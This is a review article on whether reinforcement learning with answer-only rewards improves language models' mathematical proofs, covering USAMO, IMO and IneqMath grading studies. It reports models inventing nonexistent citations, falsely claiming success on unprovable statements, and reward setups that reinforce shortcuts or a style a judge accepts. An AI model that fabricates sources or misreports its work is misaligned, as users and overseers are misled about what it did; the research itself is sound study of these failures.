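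Wen and colleagues expect training to make incorrect reasoning less likely to reach a right answer, which would widen the difference in reward between valid and invalid reasoning and speed up the improvement. In the idealized example, however, responses with wrong answers disappear first, so the share of invalid responses that reach a right answer rises from 17 percent towards 100. The difference in reward vanishes, and the improvement stops with valid solutions at 40 percent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in some cases, and that training could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

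Their experiments compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it by RLVR. An eight-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1-0528 judged each chain of thought three times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

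Some of the base model's right answers had very bad arguments. One AIME problem asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that all its blue vertices land where red ones had been. The model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue vertices, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct numbers are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model's final probability of 115/256 is still right. It seems unlikely that the errors cancelled by chance, and the model may well have seen the answer in its training data. The 2025 AIME is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

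Wen and colleagues also repeated the RLVR training and measured the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising on both easy and hard training questions, whereas under the idealized argument it should stay fixed. This result is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it favours the view that sound methods spread. But the improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with correct reasoning.

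The main weakness is the judge. Training may have taught the model to write in a style that an R1-based judge is more likely to accept, and judging three times doesn't help much if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but their published examples show the judge finding errors in the base model's work. Evidence that it catches errors in the trained model's more polished work would be more useful.

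*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a similar result on GSM8K but interprets it more cautiously. RLVR reduced the errors that a judge model found in individual steps, especially on problems where training had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The paper describes this as an improvement in local coherence and warns that it does not establish validity, since steps can follow smoothly from one another in an argument that fails as a whole.

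### Problems and tasks where reasoning did not improve

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tested whether good methods transfer between problems. They trained three small models with GRPO and looked at hard questions, which they defined as those a model initially got right less than 10 percent of the time. Depending on the model, accuracy stayed below 10 percent on between 16.7 and 30.2 percent of these questions, even though some responses had earned the reward during training. Making sure that each group of eight responses included a right one didn't help, and neither did removing the drift penalty.

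GPT-5-mini tended to give low scores to the reasoning behind right answers to these questions. In one example, a model had to find the volume of a region. It described the region as a flat square, gave the square an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 without explanation and got the correct answer, 32. The researchers also compared the parameter changes that right answers to different questions would produce. The changes for these questions had little in common with those for the rest of the training set.

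This supports part of the shared-parameter argument. Training on other problems doesn't reinforce a lucky argument that works on only one, and here the reward didn't make such arguments common. But the sound methods the models were learning from other questions didn't transfer to these questions either. With longer training, accuracy on some of them suddenly rose while performance on the validation questions fell, which suggests memorization. The models had at most three billion parameters, so larger ones may transfer methods better.

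In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use the reasoning they write. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of automatically generated task, many of them puzzles. To measure how much the reasoning affected the answer, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and had the model answer immediately. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and tested whether another model could recover it from the remaining text without seeing the question.

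Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 17 another model became less able to recover the answer from the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. Geometry was among the tasks that improved, and there the model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections. On matrix puzzles, its reasoning often shrank to a vague plan.

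These results show that accuracy can rise without better reasoning when a task doesn't require written steps. They apply only partly to contest mathematics, where long calculations are hard to do without writing them down. The measures also don't test whether the reasoning is valid, because an answer can depend heavily on a chain of thought that contains a false step.

### What survives without the idealization

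Real training still does not directly favour a valid solution over an invalid one when both reach the right answer. The predicted rise in accuracy also holds in a more realistic setting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 and proves that the probability of success settles above the reference model's.

Wen and colleagues saw the share of valid reasoning rise, which contradicts the prediction of a fixed ratio. Shared parameters plausibly explain the rise, but the same mechanism can favour shortcuts if they earn more reward on the training questions, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

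The drift penalty also behaves less neatly than the formula suggests. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a β of 0.001, accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply, which suggests that the penalty did not preserve the variety of the base model's solutions. DeepSeek also regularly replaces the reference model. In theory, doing so k times is like dividing β by k, which would leave the ratio between two right answers unchanged. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence but reports that, in preference training, replacing the reference model gave significantly better results than lowering β. The outcome therefore depends on the path that training takes as well as on its theoretical optimum.

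### Guessable answers and faulty checkers

The questions in the training set determine how often an invalid argument earns the reward. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and each correct guess gets the same reward as a proof. Blind guesses are rarely right when the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, but a model can still reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as assuming symmetry without proving it.

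The need for checkable answers also narrows the choice of questions. DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained on mathematics problems arranged to have integer answers. Wen and colleagues think this may explain why the model didn't improve on the Minerva benchmark, which has many physics problems and more free-form answers.

If valid solutions reach the right answer more often than invalid ones, they still get more reward on average when the checker makes random errors, but the difference is smaller and learning is slower. For example, a checker that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones shrinks the average difference to 93 percent of what it would be with a perfect checker.

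Consistent errors do more damage. In the earlier group of eight responses to the first inequality, two had the right answer, 3√2/2. Suppose one of them proves the result but writes the answer in the equivalent form 3/√2, which the checker fails to recognize. The proof's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, while the response that only tried a=b=c rises to +2.65. Training then discourages the proof and reinforces the shortcut. An error in the answer key is even worse, because only a faulty argument or a copying mistake can then earn the reward.

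### Problems that ask only for a proof

An answer-only reward cannot work on a problem that has no answer to find, even with better questions and checkers. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USAMO states the fact that contestants have to prove. A program that checked only whether a response ended with this fact would give a complete proof and a restatement of the problem the same reward, whether 1 or 0, so the model would learn nothing from the problem.

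Developers can turn some proof problems into questions with answers. "Prove that the minimum is 3√2/2" becomes "Find the minimum", which a program can check. But a model can then earn full reward by assuming, without proof, that the minimum occurs at a=b=c. A statement about all integers or all triangles may have no number to ask for. If answer-only training improves a model's ability to prove such statements, the improvement must carry over from problems with checkable answers.

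## How do these models do when the whole proof is marked?

In spring 2025, most reasoning models did badly on olympiad proofs. DeepSeek's R1, which got about 80 percent of the 2024 AIME questions right, earned 2 of the 42 points on the 2025 USAMO. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 98 percent of the points on the 2026 USAMO, although several other leading models earned about half.

### The 2025 USAMO

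Petrov and colleagues gave the six problems to the first of their models within hours of the contest's release. They eventually tested eleven reasoning models, and each wrote four solutions to every problem, for 264 in all. They told the models in the prompt that human judges would mark the proofs, that skipping important steps would lose them marks, and that stating the result was not enough.

Each of the four markers had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 contest, then two of them marked each 2025 problem independently. The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so they wrote their own from solutions they had found online and checked. On the first problem, a contestant could earn one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, two for the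 bound and one for finishing the argument. Evan Chen considers this kind of additive scheme too generous, so harsh marking probably doesn't explain the results.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| R1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
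| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Nearly all the points came from problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points on any of the others. Only one of the 168 solutions from the bottom seven models in the table earned full marks, an attempt by Grok 3 at problem 1. Spending more didn't help much either. The solutions from o1-pro cost $228, while those from R1-0528 cost 91 cents.

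R1-0528, o3 and o4-mini came out after the contest, so their training data could have included the problems. But they scored almost nothing on four of the six, which they probably would not have done if they had memorised solutions. The researchers added five of the models later, including the top four, and could not make them fully anonymous to the markers. With only six problems, the results clearly separate the top four from most of the others but give little evidence about the order within either group.

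### Four classes of error

The markers recorded the first serious fault in each failed solution and put it in one of four classes. The most common class was logic, which covers fallacies and unjustified leaps. Claude 3.7 made this kind of error on problem 2, which concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of a certain degree k has at least one zero coefficient, and contestants must prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root. Claude 3.7 assumed that all the roots were real and compared two divisors that shared every root but one. It showed that if the same coefficient were zero in both, then one particular coefficient built from the shared roots would also be zero. Although it had shown this for only one coefficient, it then wrote "Continuing this logic" and concluded that all the coefficients built from those roots were zero, which is impossible.

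The second class, assumption, covers proofs that rely on something unproven or false. In Problem 4, a geometry problem, o3-mini's argument works only if point C lies outside a certain circle. The solution never states this condition, and the condition is false.

In the third class of error, which Petrov and colleagues call creativity, the model chose a strategy that could not work. In Problem 3, Alice and Bob play a game, and the task is to determine who can force a win. Alice can, but most of the models, including o3-mini, tried to prove that Bob can. Models often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

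The last class of errors is algebra and arithmetic. On problem 5, R1 tested k=4 with n=7, where the sum of the fourth powers of the binomial coefficients has to be divisible by 8. R1 calculated the sum as 1,894,391, which isn't divisible by 8, and rejected k=4. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8. A parity check would have caught the mistake, because the coefficients for n=7 come in equal pairs, so the sum of their fourth powers must be even.

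Most of the models calculated well without outside software. R1 made noticeably more calculation errors than the others, but R1-0528 made no critical ones.

### Habits that may come from training

Many models put a final answer in a box, although the prompt did not ask for one and most of the problems had no final answer. On problem 5, QwQ, an open model from the Qwen team, found that the condition holds for exactly the even values of k. It then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and that such answers are usually the smallest solution, so it boxed 2. Problem 6 asks only for a proof, but Flash Thinking ended a failed attempt with the final answer "Yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof in the box.

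Petrov and colleagues attribute this habit to training methods such as GRPO. This is plausible, since R1's training required final answers in a set form, and QwQ's output referred to a requirement that was not in its prompt. But the researchers did not test the explanation, for example by comparing models trained with and without boxed answers. It also doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro well, which almost never boxed its final answer in answer-only contests, however detailed the instructions were, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform by a team that includes some of the same researchers.

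Models also generalized from a few cases to all cases. On problem 2, Flash Thinking chose the polynomial with roots 1, 2, 3, ..., n. It correctly showed that this polynomial has a divisor with no zero coefficients, then concluded that no polynomial with only real roots could meet the problem's condition. An answer-only reward may have encouraged this habit, but the USAMO solutions can't show whether it did.

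The models also tended to call a step trivial when the proof depended on it. Petrov and colleagues saw this most often in o3-mini but do not say what caused it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited sources that do not exist, especially on problems it could not solve. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, it cited works the markers could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title. In that problem, each person can divide a circle of cupcakes into enough satisfactory groups of neighbouring cupcakes, and contestants must prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone is satisfied. The lemma that Gemini attributed to the literature makes the same claim without requiring the cupcakes in a group to be neighbours, so Gemini assumed a stronger result than the one it had to prove. The researchers suspect that Gemini learned to rely on internet access during training and invents citations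 when it cannot search, but they did not test this.

They also suggest that GRPO and similar methods may not be enough for tasks that need detailed logical precision. The low scores are consistent with this, but the eleven models differ in data and size as well as training method, so the scores don't show how much of the failure was due to the reward.

### Right answers on the IMO shortlist

The USAMO is much harder than the AIME, so a low score might only mean that a model could not solve the problems. Checking a model's arguments on problems it answered correctly is a better test of whether right answers come with valid proofs. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) did this with problems from the IMO shortlist, from which each year's contest problems are chosen.

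The set contained 455 problems from 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with postgraduate training in a relevant field, judged each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect. R1 did best, with 3.8 percent of its solutions correct, followed by o3-mini with 3.3 percent and o1 with 1.9 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini had no correct solutions. The next table covers only problems with a definite final answer.

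| Model | Final answers that were right | Right answers with a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Almost all of these right answers came without a correct solution. That includes every right answer from R1, which had the highest final-answer accuracy of the five models.

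The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. They are consistent with samples as small as 12 right answers out of 19 for R1 and 14 out of 29 for o3-mini. With samples that small, one more correct solution would change the last column by seven or eight points. The problems had also been public for years, so a model could have reproduced an answer from its training data but not the proof, which would widen the gap between right answers and valid proofs.

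Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about functions. It asks for every function f on the real numbers that satisfies

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for all x and y. The model tries some simple forms, notices that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as the answer. The answer is right, but the model has not ruled out other functions. Doing so takes only a few lines. Setting y=0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), and it follows that f(−x) = −f(x) and that f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. There are then two ways to expand f((x+1)²):

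f((x+1)²) = (x+1) f(x+1) = (x+1)(f(x) + f(1))

f((x+1)²) = f(x²) + 2f(x) + f(1) = x f(x) + 2f(x) + f(1).

Setting these equal and cancelling leaves f(x) = x f(1), so there are no other solutions.

The evaluators sorted the faults into six types. They found trial and error and generalizing from a few examples more often in solutions that included a final answer, and invented facts and unjustified proposals more often in those that did not. This suggests that models take shortcuts when they have to find an answer, and make unsupported claims when they have to get from given assumptions to a given conclusion.

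Inventing facts was the most common fault in four of the five models and the second most common in the fifth. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning that rewards right final answers causes this fault. They did not mark any general models, so they can't show that this training made it more common. Their results better fit a weaker explanation, that the models may never have had a reason to stop inventing facts. The fault appeared most often on problems with no final answer, which this kind of training leaves out.

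After reading the chains of thought of R1 and Gemini, they also suggest a reason for phrases like "It is easy to show that". The models seemed to have trouble deciding which calculations to include in the final solution, so some of the missing steps may have been in the chain of thought. R1's training on solutions that gave only the key steps may have made such omissions more likely.

### How the error classes compare

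In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, which is unrelated to the R1 papers, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticised the USAMO study for having only six problems and four broad classes of error. They collected 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, and ran ten reasoning models once on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and could assign each failed one to any of ten types of error.

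Four types made up most of the errors:

- **Logic violation.** A step breaks a rule of logic or algebra. For example, a proof concludes from a<b and c<d that a−c<b−d, which fails for 0<1 and 0<5.
- **Hidden assumption.** The proof uses a theorem or operation without checking that it applies, such as differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- **Vague argument.** The proof appeals to intuition, for example by claiming that a series obviously converges because its terms get smaller.
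- **Incomplete proof.** An essential part is missing, such as one direction of an "if and only if" statement.

The schemes in the three studies roughly correspond, as the table shows.

| Fault | Petrov and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Logic | Logic violation | No separate class |
| A step relies on something unproven or false | Assumption | Hidden assumption | Inventing wrong facts |
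| A step has no argument | Logic | Vague argument | Proposal without verification |
| A few cases stand in for all | Logic | Over-generalization | Proof by example, or trial and error |
| The proof assumes its conclusion | Logic | Circular reasoning | Begging the question |
| A calculation is wrong | Algebra/arithmetic | Logic violation | Calculation mistakes |
| The strategy cannot work | Creativity | No separate class | No separate class |

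The finer classes separate errors that the single class "logic" groups together, such as a circular proof, which has to be replaced, and a vague one, which might need only a few more lines. But only the USAMO study has a class for choosing a hopeless strategy, an error that may matter more on olympiad problems than on the easier ones in the larger collection.

Guo and colleagues found a similar mix of errors across models whose accuracy ranged from 14 to almost 60 percent, and the same four types dominated at every level of difficulty. The exact mix depends on the judge, which was very strict. It sometimes called a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even though the proof used the theorem correctly. People checked a sample of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions, but not the error types it assigned.

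The researchers tried telling models to check each step, to prove any non-trivial theorem they used, or to do both. With these instructions, R1-0528's accuracy rose by at most 0.5 percentage points and fell by as much as 4.5, which is some evidence that carelessness did not cause most of these faults.

### The 2026 USAMO

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes how MathArena's researchers marked the 2026 USAMO. A jury of three language models first scored each solution, and then people reviewed every solution. The table gives the scores after that review, alongside each model's average on answer-only contests.

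| Model | Answer-only contests | 2026 USAMO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

Even the lowest USAMO score here is well above the 30 percent that R1-0528 earned in 2025. GPT-5.5 lost less than one point out of 42 on average.

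Subtracting one column from the other would be misleading, because the problems differ in difficulty and MathArena's answer-only contests include some that its researchers chose for being hard. But the models rank differently in the two columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on answers but about 21 points lower on proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on answers but about 14 points lower on proofs. So final-answer accuracy was still a poor guide to how well a model wrote proofs, at least among models that had not mastered both.

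The researchers warn that a contest with so few problems can track progress in the field but can't reliably rank models. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, a month after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems. That can't fully explain the high scores, because GPT-5.4 came out in the same month as the contest and did almost as well.

The marking also differed from 2025 in ways that could have helped the models. Before the jury saw a proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote it in a standard format without changing the mathematics, so messy presentation probably lost the models fewer points. For the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the human reviewers assumed that the jury had found all the errors and focused on marking those errors consistently, so an error that all three judges missed would not have lost any points.

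Papers also differ on the starting point. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score by a model released before the 2025 USAMO at just under 5 percent, but Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 percent, as already available. The improvement from either figure is much too large for the changes in marking to explain.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

In 2025, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model, meaning one not built only for mathematics, had reached gold-medal level on that year's IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) quotes this self-reported claim. *Beyond Benchmarks* credits a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think with gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems.

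*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed scores for the 2026 IMO. AutoFyn is a harness, a program that runs a language model many times on the same task and controls what the model can see and use. In each round, some instances of the model propose and write proofs while others review them. The next round starts with a fresh conversation and a written record of what worked and what failed. AutoFyn can also search small cases for counterexamples and use algebra software to look for errors in calculations, though a step that passes these checks may still be wrong.

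The researchers ran each of five models in AutoFyn and in its developer's coding agent. The contest took place after all five models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Developer's agent (of 42) | AutoFyn (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

These IMO marks are unofficial. A leading model that had not written the proof audited each solution, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The marking was strict, and a proof that left an essential step unproven earned no points. But the people who reported the scores also built AutoFyn, so they had an interest in the comparison. This matters less for the first column, where two models earned full or nearly full marks without AutoFyn.

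A developer's agent also gives a model more help than it had in the 2025 USAMO study, where each solution was a single response. The gains from AutoFyn show that some of the weaker models' failures did not reflect fixed limits on what they could prove. Hasan and colleagues don't isolate the cause of these gains, since the harnesses differed in running time, tools and access to outside information as well as in how they organised the work. In a companion study, Hasan, Dutta and Moon archive the marked solutions and analyse where the proofs fail.

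Even with extra work, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 never solved problem 3. Each model attempted the contest three times in each of the two harnesses, for 18 attempts in total. Repeated review can repair a gap in a proof, but it is less useful when the model hasn't found a working approach.

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model, earned full marks on the same contest in another workflow with separate sessions for solving and reviewing. This result is also self-reported. It suggests that an open model can match the best closed ones with enough support, but not that it can do so in a single response.

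MathArena's researchers arranged for the organisers of another contest, the 2025 Putnam, to mark six sets of solutions by models and agents. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the official markers used the same marking schemes as for the human contestants. They knew that the solutions came from AI systems but not which ones. MathArena's team had corrected formatting errors without changing the mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a proof-checking set-up developed for DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86 percent, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. This is stronger evidence that a model can write valid proofs for new problems than a developer's own announcement, although the score reflects both the model and the set-up.

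### Faults that remain in 2026

The best models now lose few marks on the USAMO for skipping essential steps or choosing hopeless strategies. Their writing has improved too. MathArena's markers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with clear sections, claims and lemmas. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini also wrote clearly, but it left gaps by calling steps trivial instead of proving them.

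Some open models still have this kind of fault. Solutions by Qwen3.5-397B were often too short and left out important details, while those by GLM 5 had long paragraphs that were hard to follow. Across its tests, *Beyond Benchmarks* finds a larger gap between open and closed models on proofs and other demanding tasks than on final answers. But closed models can also be weak at proofs, as Claude Opus 4.6's score shows.

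The models' approach to geometry has changed less. In the 2025 study, nine of the 44 solutions to problem 4 were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations instead of geometric ideas. Many models still did this on the 2026 USAMO. Such proofs can be valid, but they are tedious to check and do little to explain why the result is true.

Neither the MathArena nor the AutoFyn report counts boxed answers or invented citations, so it is harder to say how their frequency has changed. Test designers have at least discouraged invented citations. For the 2025 IMO, the prompt in *MathArena* (2025) told models that they could cite only well-known theorems, such as those with their own Wikipedia page, and that they would score zero for using obscure results from papers.

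False claims of success have been more persistent. In the 2025 USAMO study, the notable exceptions were two of o3's answers to problem 2, which acknowledged that it could not give a rigorous solution. In 2026, MathArena's researchers asked models to prove false statements based on recent research papers, and gave credit for pointing out the error or admitting failure. GPT-5.5 scored 72 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 38 percent, despite earning 95 percent on the USAMO, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than 5 percent.

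## Do reasoning models prove better than general models, or only answer better?

R1's high AIME score and low USAMO score do not by themselves show that it finds answers it cannot prove, because USAMO problems are also much harder. A model that could solve most AIME problems and almost no USAMO problems would get similar scores even if it wrote a perfect proof for every problem it could solve.

A cleaner test is to grade each solution twice, once for its answer and once for its argument. Grading general models the same way can also show whether reasoning models produce more valid proofs or only more right answers. On the IneqMath inequality problems, R1 gave more right answers than GPT-4o but hardly more solutions with sound arguments. Some later reasoning models did much better on both measures.

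Such a test gives two useful figures, the number of valid solutions and the share of right answers that have valid arguments, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a general model answers 40 of 100 problems correctly, 20 with valid arguments, and a reasoning model answers 70 correctly, 28 with valid arguments. The reasoning model produces more valid solutions, but only 40 percent of its right answers have valid arguments, compared with 50 percent for the general model. Its share can be lower simply because its extra right answers are on harder problems.

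### How IneqMath marks a solution

Sheng and colleagues commissioned 200 new test problems from olympiad medallists so that models were unlikely to have seen them. Other experts checked them and moved the easier ones out of the test. In 96 problems, the model must find the best constant in an inequality. In the other 104, it must choose the relation between two expressions from six options, so a random guess is right about one time in six.

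The prompt asks for clear, rigorous and logically sound steps. Five judges, all language models with narrow instructions, then examine the solution. One compares the final answer with the reference answer, and each of the others looks for one kind of fault:

- **Toy cases.** The solution draws a general conclusion from particular values.
- **Logical gaps.** The solution skips a step that needs justification or makes an unsupported claim.
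- **Numerical approximation.** The argument relies on a rounded value, such as 1.414 for √2.
- **Calculation.** The arithmetic is wrong. This judge turns the calculations into Python code and runs them.

Overall accuracy is the share of solutions that pass all five judges. The researchers tested the judges against human labels on 80 solutions to a separate set of problems. The answer judge agreed with the labels every time, the toy-case judge 91 percent of the time, and the judges for gaps and approximations 96 percent of the time. The calculation judge agreed only 71 percent of the time, partly because it failed to extract some of the sums it was supposed to check. A single judge asked to check everything at once did poorly.

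The researchers published one disagreement for each of the four step judges, and in every case the judge had accepted a faulty solution. The logical-gap judge found nothing wrong with a solution to a problem that asks for the smallest C such that x(x−y)(z−x) ≤ C whenever x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. The solution assumes "without loss of generality" that y=z=1, which leaves −x(1−x)². This expression has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, and the solution gives 4/27 as its answer. That answer is right, because the original expression equals 4/27 at x=2/3, y=0, z=1 and never exceeds it. But the solution reached it by changing the sign of the minimum of the wrong function.

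### General and reasoning models on the same inequalities

The table gives results for some of the 29 models in the paper, plus two general models from the IneqMath leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Kimi K2 Instruct. The reasoning models could write at most 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Type | Right answers | Overall accuracy | Right answers that passed every step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
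| Grok 3 | General | 54.5% | 3.5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | General | 54.5% | 7.0% | 13% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | General | 62.5% | 9.0% | 14% |
| R1 | Reasoning | 49.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Grok 3 mini | Reasoning | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |

Most of the reasoning models answered more problems correctly than GPT-4o and Grok 3, but their lead in overall accuracy was much smaller. Grok 3 mini gave 34 more right answers than Grok 3 but only five more solutions that passed every judge. Kimi K2, a general model, matched o1 on answers and slightly beat it on overall accuracy. Only o4-mini is clearly ahead of the general models in the last column.

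Across the models in the paper's results table, the logical-gap judge failed 85 percent of solutions and the toy-case judge about 60 percent. About 27 percent failed for approximation and 7 percent for calculation. Larger models tended to give more right answers, but size made much less difference to overall accuracy.

The published examples show both kinds of model relying on particular cases. Asked to compare two expressions in a, b and c, GPT-4.1, a general model, tried a few sets of values and chose the relation they supported. The reasoning model o4-mini had to find the greatest value of abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab for positive numbers adding up to 5. It asserted that any maximum inside the permitted range must occur where all five numbers are equal, because the expression stays the same when the letters rotate. It then calculated the value there, 5, and gave it as the overall maximum.

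Both models answered correctly, but neither proved its answer. o4-mini's version looks more like a proof because it presents the guess as a consequence of symmetry. The same reasoning would give the wrong maximum for a²b + b²c + c²a, from the second inequality in the first section.

GPT-4o had a good strategy for another problem but made a mess of the arithmetic. For the sides a, b and c of a triangle with a+b+c=3, it had to compare a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 with 13/3. Writing a=x+y, b=y+z and c=z+x turns the expression into

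(4/3)( (x+y+z)³ − xyz ), with x+y+z = 3/2.

The product xyz is at most (1/2)³, or 1/8, so the expression is at least 13/3. GPT-4o chose the right relation despite making two errors in deriving this bound. It calculated (1/2)³ as 1/6, which should have led to a lower bound of 77/18, but it made a second error and got 79/18, slightly more than 13/3. It then wrote that the expression equals 13/3 when all three sides are 1, and did not point out that this contradicts its bound.

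### What R1 gained over general models

R1 answered 99 of the 200 problems correctly, and GPT-4o answered 75. R1's whole advantage came from the problems that asked for a constant, which it got right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for GPT-4o. On the problems about relations, R1 scored 32.7 percent and GPT-4o 34.6 percent.

Ten of R1's solutions passed all five judges, compared with six of GPT-4o's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. R1 avoided some faults more often. The toy-case judge passed 57 percent of R1's solutions and 32 percent of GPT-4o's, and the logical-gap judge passed 17.5 percent and 3.5 percent. But solutions that avoided one fault usually had another or gave a wrong answer, so R1 still produced few valid solutions.

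V3 would be a better comparison because R1 comes from the same base model, but the version on the IneqMath leaderboard, V3-0324, is an update from March 2025, two months after R1. It gave 109 right answers and 14 solutions that passed every judge, both slightly more than R1. DeepSeek may have used what it learned from R1 to improve V3, so this result does not show that R1's reinforcement learning was useless. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 got twice as many AIME questions right as the original V3. But on IneqMath, R1 had no measurable advantage in valid solutions over either general model.

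The 10,000-token limit may have lowered R1's score. A model that reaches the limit while still working cannot finish its solution, and this affects models with long chains of thought more than general ones. The leaderboard has no result for the original R1 with a higher limit.

Many newer models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model's size or base training. The leaderboard has several such models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lists each in only one mode. Comparing the modes would show what the long chain of thought adds on a particular problem, but not what reinforcement learning adds, because the same trained parameters also produce the short responses. To measure that, researchers need versions of a model from before and after the training. Wen and colleagues compared such versions and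 found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose during training.

### Longer reasoning helps some models prove more

A higher token limit changes the comparison for several reasoning models. The next table gives IneqMath leaderboard results for the same models at two limits. Each entry in the second and third columns shows final-answer accuracy, then overall accuracy.

| Model | 10,000 tokens | Higher limit | Right answers that passed every step judge, higher limit |
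|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% / 8.0% | 68.0% / 7.5% (40,000) | 11% |
| R1-0528 | 12.0% / 4.5% | 73.0% / 9.5% (40,000) | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 32.5% / 12.0% | 73.0% / 15.5% (30,000) | 21% |
| o3 | 37.0% / 21.0% | 72.0% / 37.0% (40,000) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% / 6.0% | 68.0% / 43.5% (30,000) | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% / 28.0% | 66.5% / 47.0% (30,000) | 71% |

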